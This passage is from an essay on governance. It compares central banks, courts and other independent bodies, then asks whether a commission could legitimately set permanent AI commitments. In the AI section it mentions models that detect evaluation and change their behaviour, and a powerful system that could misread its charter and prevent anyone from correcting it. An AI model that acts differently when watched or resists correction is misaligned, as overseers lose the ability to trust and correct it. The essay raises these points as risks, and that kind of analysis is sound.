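| Polish Constitutional Tribunal, 2015 | Enforce the constitution | Not over rulings | Constitutional amendment | Constitutional amendment | Partly: annulled rules can return by amendment | Reasons and dissents | No agreed measure |
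| Meta's Oversight Board | Rule on posts under Meta's own policies | Trustees, for breaking the code of conduct | Nobody on a single post; Meta can rewrite the policy | Meta, by ending its funding | Mostly: a post can go back up | Reasons and dissents, but panels stay secret | Share of its advice that Meta follows |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect directors for humanity's long-term benefit | One-year terms; trustees choose successors | Founders may be able to block one director | All seven founders and a shareholder majority | Directors yes, a harmful release perhaps not | Names and share filings | No agreed measure |
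| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint the company's board, hold back unsafe models | The foundation's own directors | No outside override | Its directors, after notice to two attorneys general | A withheld model can come out later; a harmful release may be permanent | Terms agreed with the attorneys general | No agreed measure |

Poland's constitutional tribunal had much stronger legal protection than the Bundesbank. Repealing its powers required a constitutional amendment, whereas a simple majority could have rewritten the Bundesbank Act. Yet the tribunal lost its independence within about fourteen months of the 2015 election, while the Bundesbank kept its independence for four decades. How hard it is to revoke a body's powers lawfully is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stay independent, because much depends on whether people will defend it.

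### Approval of decisions and acceptance of the body

Political scientists use David Easton's terms to distinguish two kinds of support for an institution. Specific support is approval of what the institution has recently done. Diffuse support is a willingness to accept its decisions, including unwelcome ones, because people believe it has the right to make them. Valdini and Shortell (2019) quote a 1968 study on how diffuse support can exist without specific support. People may think a ruling is wrongheaded and some of the judges are unworthy of their office, but still accept the ruling if they regard the court as generally impartial, just and competent.

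In December 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped a recount of votes in Florida, which settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. His opponent, Al Gore, said he strongly disagreed with the ruling but accepted it. *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* used a national survey about this dispute to examine whether courts can lead people to accept outcomes they oppose. According to its summary of earlier research, courts seem able to do this for some types of decision, under some circumstances.

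Only diffuse support, which is support for an institution regardless of whether people like its particular decisions, protects a body in a conflict. Conflicts start when the body has just done something unpopular with the government and often with most voters, so approval of its recent decisions is then at its lowest. A court also has no police force, so it relies on officials to obey it and on voters to punish a government that disobeys.

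A court needs the support of voters who like the government's policy but would object to defying the judges, because voters who dislike the policy will oppose it anyway. Suppose that 55 per cent of voters favour a law that a court has struck down. If none of them cares about the court, the government can ignore the ruling and keep its majority. If one in five of them would abandon the government for defying the court, its support falls to 44 per cent. Poland's Law and Justice party seems to have had few such voters, since it refused to publish the tribunal's rulings and won the next election in 2019. In Germany in 1956, by contrast, even small-business groups sided with the Bundesbank's predecessor, the Bank deutscher Länder, although they would obviously have benefited from cheaper credit.

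### Where support for courts comes from

*On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998) analysed public attitudes to high courts in eighteen countries and found that the US Supreme Court was not unique in being held in high esteem. People tended to give courts credit for decisions they liked without penalising them for decisions they disliked. Satisfaction with decisions was also more closely connected to diffuse support in older courts, probably because those courts had pleased different groups at different times. However, the study compared old courts with new ones and did not follow courts as they aged, so the difference could have other explanations, since old courts often belong to old democracies.

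Who wins affects how goodwill towards a court is spread. Suppose each welcome ruling adds 2 points to a person's goodwill and each unwelcome one takes away 1. If ten rulings please two equal camps five times each, everyone gains 5 points. If the same camp wins all ten, the average gain is still 5, but that camp's members gain 20 points each while the others lose 10, so half the country would now want a different court.

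Democrats in the United States have moved in roughly this direction. The share of them with at least a fair amount of trust in the judicial branch fell from 58 per cent in 2020 to 23 per cent by September 2026, according to Gallup polling reported by Lotz (2026) in *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*. Trust among independents fell by some 20 points, to 42 per cent. In Gallup's series, which began in 1972, trust among Americans overall first fell below half in September 2022, about three months after the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

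Republicans' approval of the Court has also become less secure. Semafor's *Republicans drive SCOTUS approval to new low, poll finds* (2026) reported that it fell from 79 per cent in September 2025 to 58 per cent in July 2026, after the Court ruled against President Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Only 12 per cent of Democrats approved, and the overall rating was 33 per cent, which Jones (2026), in *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*, calls the lowest in Gallup's 26-year trend by a significant margin. According to The Daily Beast's *Supreme Court's Tanking Approval Rating Hits Record Low*, Gallup suggested that the few rulings against Trump affected Republicans' views more than the many in his favour. That would be the opposite of the pattern Gibson and his colleagues found in the 1990s.

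The two kinds of support moved at different speeds. Between September 2025 and September 2026, approval of the Court fell from 42 to 34 per cent. Trust in the judicial branch was 46 per cent, down from 47 to 49 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to ABC Color's *Supremo de EEUU inicia periodo de sesiones con valoración ciudadana* (2026). But the Democrats' longer decline suggests that repeated defeats eventually wear down the deeper kind of support too. Trust is only a rough measure of that support, because someone can distrust judges and still think everyone should obey them.

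### Where support for central banks comes from

The best evidence on trust in the ECB comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey. *Explaining EU citizens’ trust in the ECB in normal and crisis times* (Ehrmann, Stracca and Soudan, 2012) uses individual answers from 1999 to 2010. The ECB began with more trust than most national institutions, then lost much of it in the financial crisis. The paper attributes the fall up to spring 2010 to the worsening economy, a general loss of trust in European institutions, and trouble at commercial banks.

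The ECB did not supervise commercial banks at the time, so people were partly blaming it for something outside its powers. People who knew more about the ECB trusted it more, especially during the crisis. Understanding the bank's job may protect it from unfair blame, although people who follow central banking may also already be more sympathetic to it.

The inflation of 2021–23 was a more direct test, because controlling inflation is the ECB's main task. For a time, more people distrusted the ECB than trusted it. By autumn 2023, 43 per cent of people in the euro area trusted it, 42 per cent did not and 15 per cent did not know, according to the ECB. Among those who gave an opinion, about 51 per cent trusted it, compared with an average of 62.5 per cent between 2000 and 2011.

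Support for the euro itself is much higher, at 82 per cent in the euro area in spring 2026, according to Investor.bg's *82% от хората в еврозоната подкрепят еврото*. Many people who distrust the bank evidently want to keep its currency, so politicians have less incentive to attack the whole arrangement directly.

The two kinds of support diverged more clearly in Australia, where inflation rose sharply from the start of 2026. Within six months, the public's belief that the Reserve Bank of Australia had met or would meet its goals collapsed, but trust in the bank stayed relatively stable over the year, according to The Nightly's *Report reveals maintaining trust in RBA could help keep inflation under control* (2026). However, this covers only a year, and the American figures suggest that trust can take several years to fall.

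### Which condition did most to win acceptance?

A narrow mandate seems to matter less to the public than Majone's and Tucker's theories might suggest. The courts that Gibson and his colleagues studied enforced broad constitutional texts, and many people still respected them. The ECB has a much narrower task, yet the public blamed it for bank failures. A narrow mandate mainly helps legislators, judges and economists, who read it and compare it with what the institution does.

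Public acceptance of these bodies is easier to interpret when their powers can be revoked, though the possibility of revocation probably did little to make any of them popular. German parliaments could easily have ended the Bundesbank's autonomy and chose not to, which is fairly good evidence of consent. The ECB's unchanged mandate is much weaker evidence, since a single EU government can block a change that the other twenty-six want.

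The effect of openness on trust is uncertain. In *Transparency and Trust*, Horvath and Katuscakova (2015) combined nearly half a million Eurobarometer responses from 2000 to 2011 with a 0-to-15 index of the ECB's transparency. They estimated that greater transparency raised trust up to a point and then reduced it. But the ECB's score rose from 8.5 in 2000 to 11 in 2004 and then stayed there through the financial crisis. The apparent harm from openness may therefore partly reflect the crisis, although they controlled for inflation, unemployment and share prices.

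In a Dutch household survey, people who thought the ECB was open trusted it more, but their impressions had little connection with how open it actually was. The Bundesbank won great trust while keeping its council's minutes private. Openness is still valuable because it lets critics find errors, even if few other people notice how open an institution is.

Good results are the strongest explanation for public trust, at least in central banks. The Bundesbank earned its reputation over decades of low inflation, and the ECB lost trust when the economy deteriorated. But people also judge by results outside an institution's mandate. In *Inflation, unemployment, and institutional trust*, Popova, Nikolova and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million people in 148 countries between 2006 and 2023. They found that high unemployment was much more strongly linked than inflation to low confidence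 in national governments. A central bank that lowers inflation by slowing the economy may therefore meet its target but reduce confidence in the government, which gives ministers a motive to attack it.

### Judging a central bank and judging a court

When British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in 2022, the Bank of England's defenders and critics could agree that it had missed its target by about nine points, though they disagreed about whose fault it was. Canadians cannot use a statistic to settle whether their Supreme Court was right about Quebec's ban on religious symbols, because those who disagree about the ruling also disagree about what would make it right.

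A visible number such as the inflation rate makes a central bank easier to hold to account, but does not necessarily make it popular. Research cited by the ECB finds that consumers follow inflation more closely when it is high than when it is low and stable, so a central bank may get more blame for failing than credit for succeeding. Banque de France's *Inflation and trust in the central bank in non-advanced economies* (2025) reports that, across 100 countries, higher inflation went with lower trust, especially where the central bank had an inflation target. A published target may strengthen this link by making failure easier to recognise.

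The number also covers only part of what central banks do. It is of little use in judging whether a bank should have bought a particular government's bonds or rescued an insurer, and on such questions a central bank is in much the same position as a court.

Courts have to rely on reasons, fair procedure and the way their judges are chosen. Detailed reasons let lawyers and later judges test a decision, but hardly anyone else will read the 500 pages on Quebec's law. Reasons also don't reliably distinguish an independent court from a captured one, since the courts of Hungary and Poland kept writing them after being captured by their governments. A fair procedure gives the losing side a hearing, but it is worth little if that side thinks the judges had already decided.

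Appointment is therefore probably the most important of these for a court that decides divisive questions. In Germany, rival parties share in choosing the judges who rule against them, whereas a bare majority of the US Senate can confirm a justice. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, 43 per cent of Americans called the Supreme Court too conservative, 17 per cent called it too liberal, and a record low of 35 per cent thought it about right. The appointment rule cannot fully explain these views, because the Senate could confirm justices by a bare majority for most of the Court's history, including periods when the Court was widely trusted.

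### Would the survivors have survived anyway?

People cite the Bundesbank and the German court as precedents because they lasted, but that may have been due to luck rather than design. Suppose countries create 100 independent bodies, half with narrow mandates, and each has a one-in-five chance of losing its independence in any decade, whatever its design. After forty years about 41 will still be independent, including about 20 with narrow mandates. Someone who studied only those 20 could conclude that narrow mandates work, although in this example they made no difference. Testing whether a feature helps requires comparing how often bodies with and without it failed.

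Many independent bodies are also too young to have been tested much. Most of the regulators in the inventory that Bovens and Schillemans cite date from the 1990s or later. The number of such bodies stopped growing in about 2000, and in some countries it has fallen.

Luck helped the Bundesbank, because its predecessor might have come under cabinet control in 1951 without an unrelated quarrel about federalism. Another explanation is that elites protect these institutions out of self-interest. Posen argued that financiers protect central banks that fight inflation, and Ginsburg that politicians protect courts as long as they fear losing elections. If either is right, a body with the same rules would fail once the elites protecting it no longer needed it.

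Public habit may also matter. *The Cultural Origins of Institutional Trust* compared euro-area regions and found that people trusted the ECB less where they trusted one another less. The ECB has the same mandate and rules in every region, so its design cannot explain these differences. The paper used regions' historical literacy rates and political institutions to argue that culture was the cause. But habit does not easily explain sudden changes in trust, such as the loss during the financial crisis.

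Trust may also influence design. Berggren and colleagues, as described by Horvath and Katuscakova, found that central banks were most independent in countries where social trust was either high or low, and less independent where it was moderate. Their explanation was that trusting societies can agree on central bank independence more easily, while distrustful ones need it more.

The objection is weakest against the claim that independence lowers inflation, because the large statistical studies included central banks where governments often replaced the governor. It is much stronger against claims about why the public accepts these bodies, particularly courts, where the argument rests on a few famous cases. The failures of the Hungarian and Polish courts add a little evidence. Both courts published reasons and dissents, as Germany's does, but one party could fill their vacancies alone. That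 fits the view that appointment matters most, but India's Supreme Court has also lasted, and its judges choose their own successors.

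## Could a body setting permanent AI commitments meet the conditions

A central bank that sets the wrong interest rate can change it at the next meeting, and if it keeps getting the rate wrong, legislators can usually rewrite its mandate. Some writers on advanced AI expect that people will be able to make decisions that no later meeting, legislature or generation could change. A permanent AI-era commitment is such a decision about values or institutions, made during the transition to advanced AI.

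Such a commitment might be a constitution for powerful AI systems, a set of values that the systems would apply and nobody could rewrite. AI companies already train models on documents they call constitutions, but these are easy to revise. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* points out that Anthropic could change the one for its Claude models tomorrow. A commitment could also be a lasting rule on whether anyone may own, copy or delete digital minds, and whether these minds can vote. Digital minds are AI systems or computer copies of human brains that might have interests of their own. Another commitment could divide the resources of space among countries or people before anyone can reach them.

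No public body has the power to make permanent AI commitments, so testing the idea requires a hypothetical one. Suppose legislatures create a commission of experts, appoint its members for long terms, forbid governments to instruct them, and let them make such commitments.

### Why advanced AI could make a decision last

Governments have often tried to make their arrangements permanent and have always failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists the usual causes of failure: foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argues that AGI could remove all of these causes.

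The argument starts from the premise that written texts lose most of what their writers thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with a charter's drafters could answer such questions on their behalf, and engineers could store it without loss. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of damage. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that one fire or earthquake could not destroy them all.

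The institution would also need staff who carried out the stored values faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI systems could replace both. The institution could test these systems in simulated emergencies, regularly reset them to their original state, and have many copies vote on doubtful cases. If it also had unrivalled economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a competitor.

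Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and suppressing rivals are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their values, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system chosen values. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a society that accepted complete stagnation could probably achieve it. They say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely.

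All this is still speculative. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, but later listed it among the weakest points in that case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* covers the subject much more fully, but nobody, including the commission, could run a million-year experiment to test whether lock-in would last that long.

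### Tucker's criteria, one at a time

Tucker's first condition is that the legislature can specify the goal. Legislators could define some commitments quite precisely, such as a ban on a named weapon, and a stored AI interpreter could resolve ambiguities in the written text. But a commission free to decide which values a charter should preserve would fail this condition, because it would be choosing its own goal. The interpreter would not help, because it could only record what the commission meant. Legislators could meet the condition by writing the charter themselves and asking experts to check the drafting, but they would then have delegated very little.

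The next requirement is that society's preferences be stable and concern a major social cost. The second part is easy to show, since a bad permanent decision could harm more people than have ever lived. Almost everyone also rejects certain outcomes, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that many groups would agree to rule out some catastrophes for good. But few people have settled opinions about the rights of a copied mind or the ownership of distant planets. In his lecture on *Unelected Power*, Tucker mentions Edmund Burke's idea that institutions earn their entrenchment by passing the test of time. Opposition to high inflation has passed a similar test, but no view about digital minds has had time to. The commission could therefore meet this requirement for a few prohibitions but would fail it for almost everything else.

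The best argument for the commission is that it could make promises between rivals credible. Suppose two rival powers each have an even chance of gaining control of space. Each values all of space's resources at 10 and half of them at 8, because half would buy nearly everything it wants. Sharing gives each power 8 for certain, while a contest gives 5 on average, so both would promise to share. But whichever power gained control could then move from 8 to 10 by breaking the promise, and both know this in advance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could solve such problems, because the rivals could jointly build systems designed to uphold the compromise and give them the military means to enforce it.

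This argument covers only part of what the commission would do. Using a formal model in which two factions with different preferences take turns in power, Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet found that narrow mandates are credible when policymakers' bias comes from time inconsistency, but not when it comes from a difference in preferences. If people in 2150 reject a rule on digital minds because they have learned more about consciousness, they are disagreeing with the people who made the rule, not giving in to a temptation they would have wanted somebody to block. The commission passes this test for bargains between rivals, but a bargain needs to last only as long as somebody could gain by breaking it, which may be much less than for ever.

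Tucker also wants tools that people confidently expect to work, and outside experts who can judge how an agency uses them. Engineers understand error correction very well, and universities, companies and governments all employ people who study AI. But these experts do not yet know how to make an AI system hold a chosen set of values, let alone for a century. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Good test results may therefore not predict what the systems will do afterwards. The commission fails this criterion today, though it might pass after further research. Acting before then would be especially dangerous, because a system could misread its charter and be powerful enough to prevent anyone from correcting it.

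The commission clearly fails the condition that is hardest for it to meet, the ban on big choices about distribution, values or political power. It could argue that some decision about digital minds or space is unavoidable, and that experts with no stake in the outcome would make it more fairly than politicians. That may be true, but the commission would be conceding that the choice is a big one. If every digital mind gets a vote, anyone who can afford to run a million copies of a sympathetic mind can win an election, so the rule determines who governs. If no digital mind ever gets a vote and some turn out to be conscious, the rule creates a permanent underclass. Wallach warned in his review of *Unelected Power* that handing such conflicts to an agency only relocates them, and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations.

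Majone's limit is slightly different, because he would allow an unelected body to make society as a whole better off but not to redistribute. He would therefore leave the choice between rules for dividing space to elected politicians, even if every rule benefited everyone. For example, two rules could both leave every country better off than it is now, while one gives half of space to a single country and the other gives every person an equal share. The choice between them is purely distributive. This would remain true even if, as a defender could say, dividing the other planets takes nothing from anyone because nobody owns them, or if AI made the world so rich that everybody gained under any plausible rule. By Majone's standard, the commission could work out which rules would benefit everyone, but it could not choose among them.

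Legislators must also be able to oversee the body and its regime. Before the commitment takes effect, they could do this fairly well by holding hearings, publishing drafts and refusing to ratify a bad text. A one-time decision might even get more attention than interest rates do. But Tucker says in the same lecture that the assembly's key role is to decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal a regime, and a permanent commitment would leave only the first option. He has also written for the Cato Institute that an independent central bank "exists at the assembly's pleasure". Majone, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Juan Linz, describes democracy as government *pro tempore*, or for the time being, and observes that regular elections restrain winners from using their power arbitrarily. A permanent commitment escapes that restraint, so the commission could meet this condition only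 until it acted.

The last criterion is that society can reward officials with esteem for sticking to the goal. The founders of constitutions are among the most admired people in history, and the hope of similar admiration might make the commissioners very careful. But esteem works on central bankers because colleagues and journalists judge their decisions while they are still in office. Nobody could judge the commission's work for decades. By then the charter might have shaped people's values, so they could admire the commissioners even if the commissioners had chosen badly. Esteem would probably encourage careful drafting, but it is a weak guarantee that the commissioners will serve any goal but their own.

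### A ban on one weapon and a charter of values

The commission's results depend a good deal on how much it tries to settle. The table compares a ban on one kind of weapon, which the legislature has defined, with a charter of values for all powerful AI systems, which the commission would write.

| Condition | Ban on one kind of weapon | Charter of values |
|---|---|---|
| Goal the legislature can specify | Yes | No |
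| Stable preferences about a major cost | Probably | A major cost, but no stable preferences |
| Problem of credible commitment | Yes, between rival states | Only in part |
| Reliable tools and outside experts | Partly, since inspectors can search for weapons | Not yet |
| No big choices on distribution, values or power | Mostly, though it helps states that are strong in other weapons | No |
| Majone's limit on redistribution | Mostly | No |
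| Legislative oversight | Yes, if legislators can still amend the definition | Only before adoption |
| Esteem for keeping to the goal | Yes, for inspectors who serve for years | Doubtful |

The charter would also combine many tasks in one body. Under the rules that Money and Banking reprinted, an agency should have several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, each meets the criteria separately, and combining them gives materially better results. Each mission should also have its own policy committee. A charter that covered digital minds, warfare and religious freedom would need a separate justification for each part.

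Even the ban has problems if it is permanent. A rule against moving asteroids would prevent somebody from aiming one at a city, but it would also stop people from deflecting one already on course to hit it. The drafters might include an exception for this case and miss another that is needed.

Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. An institution that could find and destroy a forbidden weapon anywhere on Earth, forever, would need surveillance and force that it could use for other purposes. A short mandate limits the institution only if somebody else is strong enough to enforce the mandate.

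### Why one choice cannot build a record

People came to trust the Bundesbank because it kept inflation low for decades. A rate-setting committee makes hundreds of decisions over such a period, so outsiders can judge how good it is, and it can learn from its mistakes.

Suppose people think a new body is equally likely to be a good one, which chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, or a mediocre one, which does so 70 per cent of the time. If its first choice turns out well, the chance that it is a good body rises only from 50 to 56 per cent. After a hundred choices, a good body will have got about 90 right and a mediocre one about 70, so most people could tell them apart. A permanent choice gives people at most one result by which to judge the body, and that result may come after everyone involved has died.

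A charter that settles several questions at once is also less likely to get all of them right than any one of them. If it contains ten independent choices and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right, the commission would need to be about 99 per cent reliable on each question.

Later review could help a great deal, but only if the reviewers are good at telling errors from sound decisions, which they may be if they have seen the results. If they corrected half of the errors and left every sound choice alone, each choice would end up right 95 per cent of the time, and the chance that all ten are right would rise to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If they also overturned one sound choice in twenty, those figures would fall to 90.5 per cent and about 37 per cent.

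These figures assume that errors are independent, but a single group of experts with one theory of value might get everything right or everything wrong. In the extreme case, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all ten choices are right and a 10 per cent chance that all ten are wrong, which would be a disaster. The figures also count any error as a failure, although some errors would matter little. The calculation shows why permanence is risky for a fallible body, but we cannot use it to estimate the odds for any real charter.

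### Advice that the commissioners cannot check

The commission would almost certainly use AI to forecast the effects of its choices, and it is unclear whether anyone could check those forecasts. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that every theory of legitimate authority tacitly assumes that the rulers and the ruled can understand one another. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability. A diligent citizen could follow a judge's 200-page ruling, even if few people read it.

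He uses central banks to show how checks on experts depend on the assumption that overseers can understand the subject. Legislators know less about money than the governor does, but with help from economists on their staff they can understand her testimony, see whether inflation is on target, and eventually replace her. These checks are partly independent, so if the bank publishes too little, legislators can still question its officials. But overseers who cannot understand the subject at all cannot use the published documents, judge the answers, or know whether to replace anyone. If three checks each miss a serious error 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases when they fail independently, but in 20 per cent when they depend on the same understanding and fail together.

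Rost applied six standards from political theory to a hypothetical superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human institution) with authority over a limited field. He found structural failures on four. He thought better design might fix two of these, the pressure to keep enlarging the system's role and the danger of depending on a single system. The other two would need new political theory, because people could neither follow the system's reasons nor effectively contest its decisions. His hypothetical system was subject to human override and regular reauthorisation. He considered these safeguards inadequate, and a permanent commitment would lack both.

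Rost himself raises the objection that his result is circular, because he applies standards that require understanding to something he has defined as beyond understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged the test. This is a fair defence of the standards, but the conclusion about superintelligence still depends heavily on the definition. Rost accepts that if better tools let people follow an AI's reasoning, the problem of public reasons would become an engineering problem.

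Rost's companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks for early signs of the same problem in six existing arrangements. Software that American courts use in sentencing is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, so disclosure would help. Disclosure helps much less with a frontier model that behaves differently under evaluation. Rost gave all the ratings himself, and he admits that the arrangements for the most capable systems may look weak only because companies designed them to be voluntary.

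Rost's argument applies to the relation between the commissioners and their AI adviser rather than to the commission directly, because human commissioners are roughly comparable to the legislators who oversee them. The commissioners can judge a mathematical proof that other people can verify, or a forecast that comes true within a year, without being as clever as the system that produced it. If the adviser says that a certain charter will produce the best society in a thousand years, they can only trust or ignore the claim. They could still sign the decision and publish reasons, but those reasons would summarize an argument that none of them had been able to assess.

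Nicholas Caputo, the legal researcher at Oxford, is more optimistic about overseeing a better-informed delegate. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts from the fact that American legislators and judges have supervised agencies that know more than they do for about a century. He draws five lessons from administrative law:

- Supervisors can balance a delegate's usefulness against the risk that it pursues its own aims.
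- They should delegate for specific, limited purposes and keep some questions for themselves.
- Procedure can partly make up for a lack of technical understanding. A court that cannot judge an agency's chemistry can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons.
- Public comment adds both information and legitimacy.
- Relying on somebody else's greater competence is sometimes sensible.

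Caputo would, for example, let an AI system propose the threshold at which a company must test a model for dangerous abilities, but an accountable human might still have to accept it. He suggests people should design the most critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous weapons themselves, or at least closely supervise any AI that does so. On this approach, the commission could use AI to gather evidence, search drafts for contradictions and answer public comments, but it should probably choose the permanent values itself. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and does not discuss permanent decisions.

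Caputo and Rost disagree about how far procedure can replace understanding. Procedure works for agencies partly because the companies they regulate hire their own experts, who tell the court when an agency's reasons are false. A commission could ask rival AI systems to criticise its adviser in the same way, although systems with similar training might make the same errors. Caputo also hopes that researchers will learn to inspect an AI's reasoning more closely than anyone can inspect an official's. Until they do, his methods suit decisions that people can revise when they discover a hidden error.

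### What makes an expert boss

Even if the commission did know best, that would not give it a right to rule, according to the American philosopher David Estlund. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, explains that he divides the case for rule by experts, or epistocracy, into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know more of these answers than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

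Estlund gave his reasons in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan over a panel of economists with power to review laws. Even if the economists do know best, reasonable citizens could doubt it, and Estlund thinks this is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept the panel's authority. Citizens would have more room to doubt a commission on AI, because economists can at least point to past forecasts, while nobody has a record of choosing values for the next million years.

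Caplan answered Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around, and without having superior knowledge. A panel that stopped voters from imposing a tariff would be protecting consumers from the majority. Mulligan similarly argues that Estlund's objection would be fatal to democracy too, since reasonable people can also doubt that majorities should rule. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that there can be legitimate bosses and that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. A central bank can give a fairly good answer, that elected legislators gave it a task and can take the task back. The commission could say that legislators gave it its task, but not that they could take it back.

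Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that Jason Brennan, another American philosopher, wants to exclude uninformed and irrational voters and thinks he can do so without committing the fallacy. If ignorance is a sufficient reason to withhold power, he does not need to show that knowledge entitles anyone to it. This is a clever defence of restricting the vote, but it counts against the commission, because nobody is competent to settle the rights of digital minds for all time and so, by his reasoning, nobody should have the power to do it.

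Other critics think Estlund's argument does not go far enough. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that it does not block every form of rule by experts. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, makes the more practical objection that obeying an expert helps people only if finding the right expert is easier than judging the question themselves, which in politics it usually is not. Patients can check a surgeon's results, but legislators choosing between rival philosophers of mind for the commission would already need to know a good deal about the answer.

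Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, used the term "guardianship" for rule by those with superior knowledge. According to Rost, Dahl thought that the knowledge and virtue it requires are practically impossible to find, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the necessary competence. This objection would apply in full to the body's human commissioners. Advanced AI could weaken half of it, because a superintelligence might have the knowledge that human guardians lack, but people would still have to establish that it was virtuous, and its intelligence alone would not show that.

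### Founders, and the risk of leaving it to others

A defender of the commission can point out that every constitution binds people who never agreed to it. Voters did not directly elect the bodies that wrote the West German and Indian constitutions, and neither body would have met Tucker's criteria, yet few people regard these constitutions as illegitimate.

But later generations could change what those founders wrote, and a new constitution can replace even Germany's unamendable principles. An AI-enforced charter would remove that power, so the fact that people had left a rule alone would no longer be evidence that they consented to it. It would also remove the last resort against a bad constitution, which is for soldiers and officials to stop obeying it.

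A stronger argument for the commission is that refusing to decide may leave the decision to somebody worse. A dictator or a company with the most advanced AI would not wait for legislators to meet Tucker's conditions. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that values might stabilise without anyone planning it, for instance if people stopped ageing and all the important technologies had been invented. It also argues that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent later.

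This shows that doing nothing is also risky. But anyone who wants power can make the same argument, including the dictator, who can say that his rivals would be worse. The argument also justifies only stopping somebody worse, not permanently settling other questions, as a charter of values would. If there is a 20 per cent chance that, without any commitment, one group will impose its values on everyone for ever, a rule that only prevented such a takeover could remove most of that risk and leave the other questions open. A full charter might remove the same risk, but it would also make the commission's own mistakes permanent.

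## Designs that limit or delay permanence

A commission could make mistakes whether it only had to prevent a takeover or had a much wider task. Its designers can make those mistakes less permanent by limiting its time in power, having it share decisions with others, or leaving a way to reopen the results.

### Five designs

The simplest design is a temporary trustee. Legislatures would make a commission fully independent for, say, ten years, after which its powers would end unless they voted to renew them. The early Banks of the United States had twenty-year charters. The American independent counsel was a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The law behind the position had to be renewed every five years, and Congress let it lapse in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's long investigation of Bill Clinton. Some draft AI laws already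 include expiry dates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

Having the commission's powers expire automatically answers the objection that legislators could control it only until it acted, because they would not need a majority to abolish it. But its decisions would have to expire too. If the commission had launched AI systems to enforce a charter, for example, those systems would otherwise keep running after it ended.

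Renewal can also become routine. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then kept extending them until March 2020. Rost cites a similar warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. In the worst case, the trustee refuses to leave. Roman dictators traditionally served for six months at most, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

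Another design lets experts propose a commitment but requires voters or legislatures to ratify it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge heard evidence on abortion and recommended ending the constitutional ban. Parliament put an amendment to a referendum, and two-thirds of voters approved it in 2018. Ratification answers Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss, because the proposers only give advice. Voters sometimes refuse to ratify, as Chile's did with two draft constitutions in 2022 and 2023.

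The proposers still have a lot of power if voters can only say yes or no, as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose policies run from 0 to 10. The present policy is 0, most voters want 5 and the experts want 10. If the experts propose 9, voters will accept it, because 9 is four points from what they want and 0 is five points away. If the present policy were 3, voters would reject anything above 7. The worse the alternative looks, the more the experts can get, so voters who feared an AI catastrophe might approve almost any charter. They would have more control if they could amend the draft or choose between several, though people born later would still have had no vote.

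One body could write a commitment and another could guard it. The Parliamentary Council wrote Germany's Basic Law and dissolved, and a new court later took over enforcing it. If the AI commissioners who wrote a commitment could not serve as its guardians, they would have less reason to give the guardians excessive powers, and nobody would judge the meaning of a text they had written. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also draws on the separation of powers and proposes spreading authority over AI among several centres that check one another.

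This design fails if the court that guards the principles starts adding its own. India's Supreme Court found permanent principles that the constitution's text does not mention, and an AI court could do the same after the commission had dissolved and could no longer correct it. Governments could also capture the court through appointments, as they did in Hungary and Poland. A legislative override like Canada's would protect against an overreaching court, but it would also weaken the commitment to the principles.

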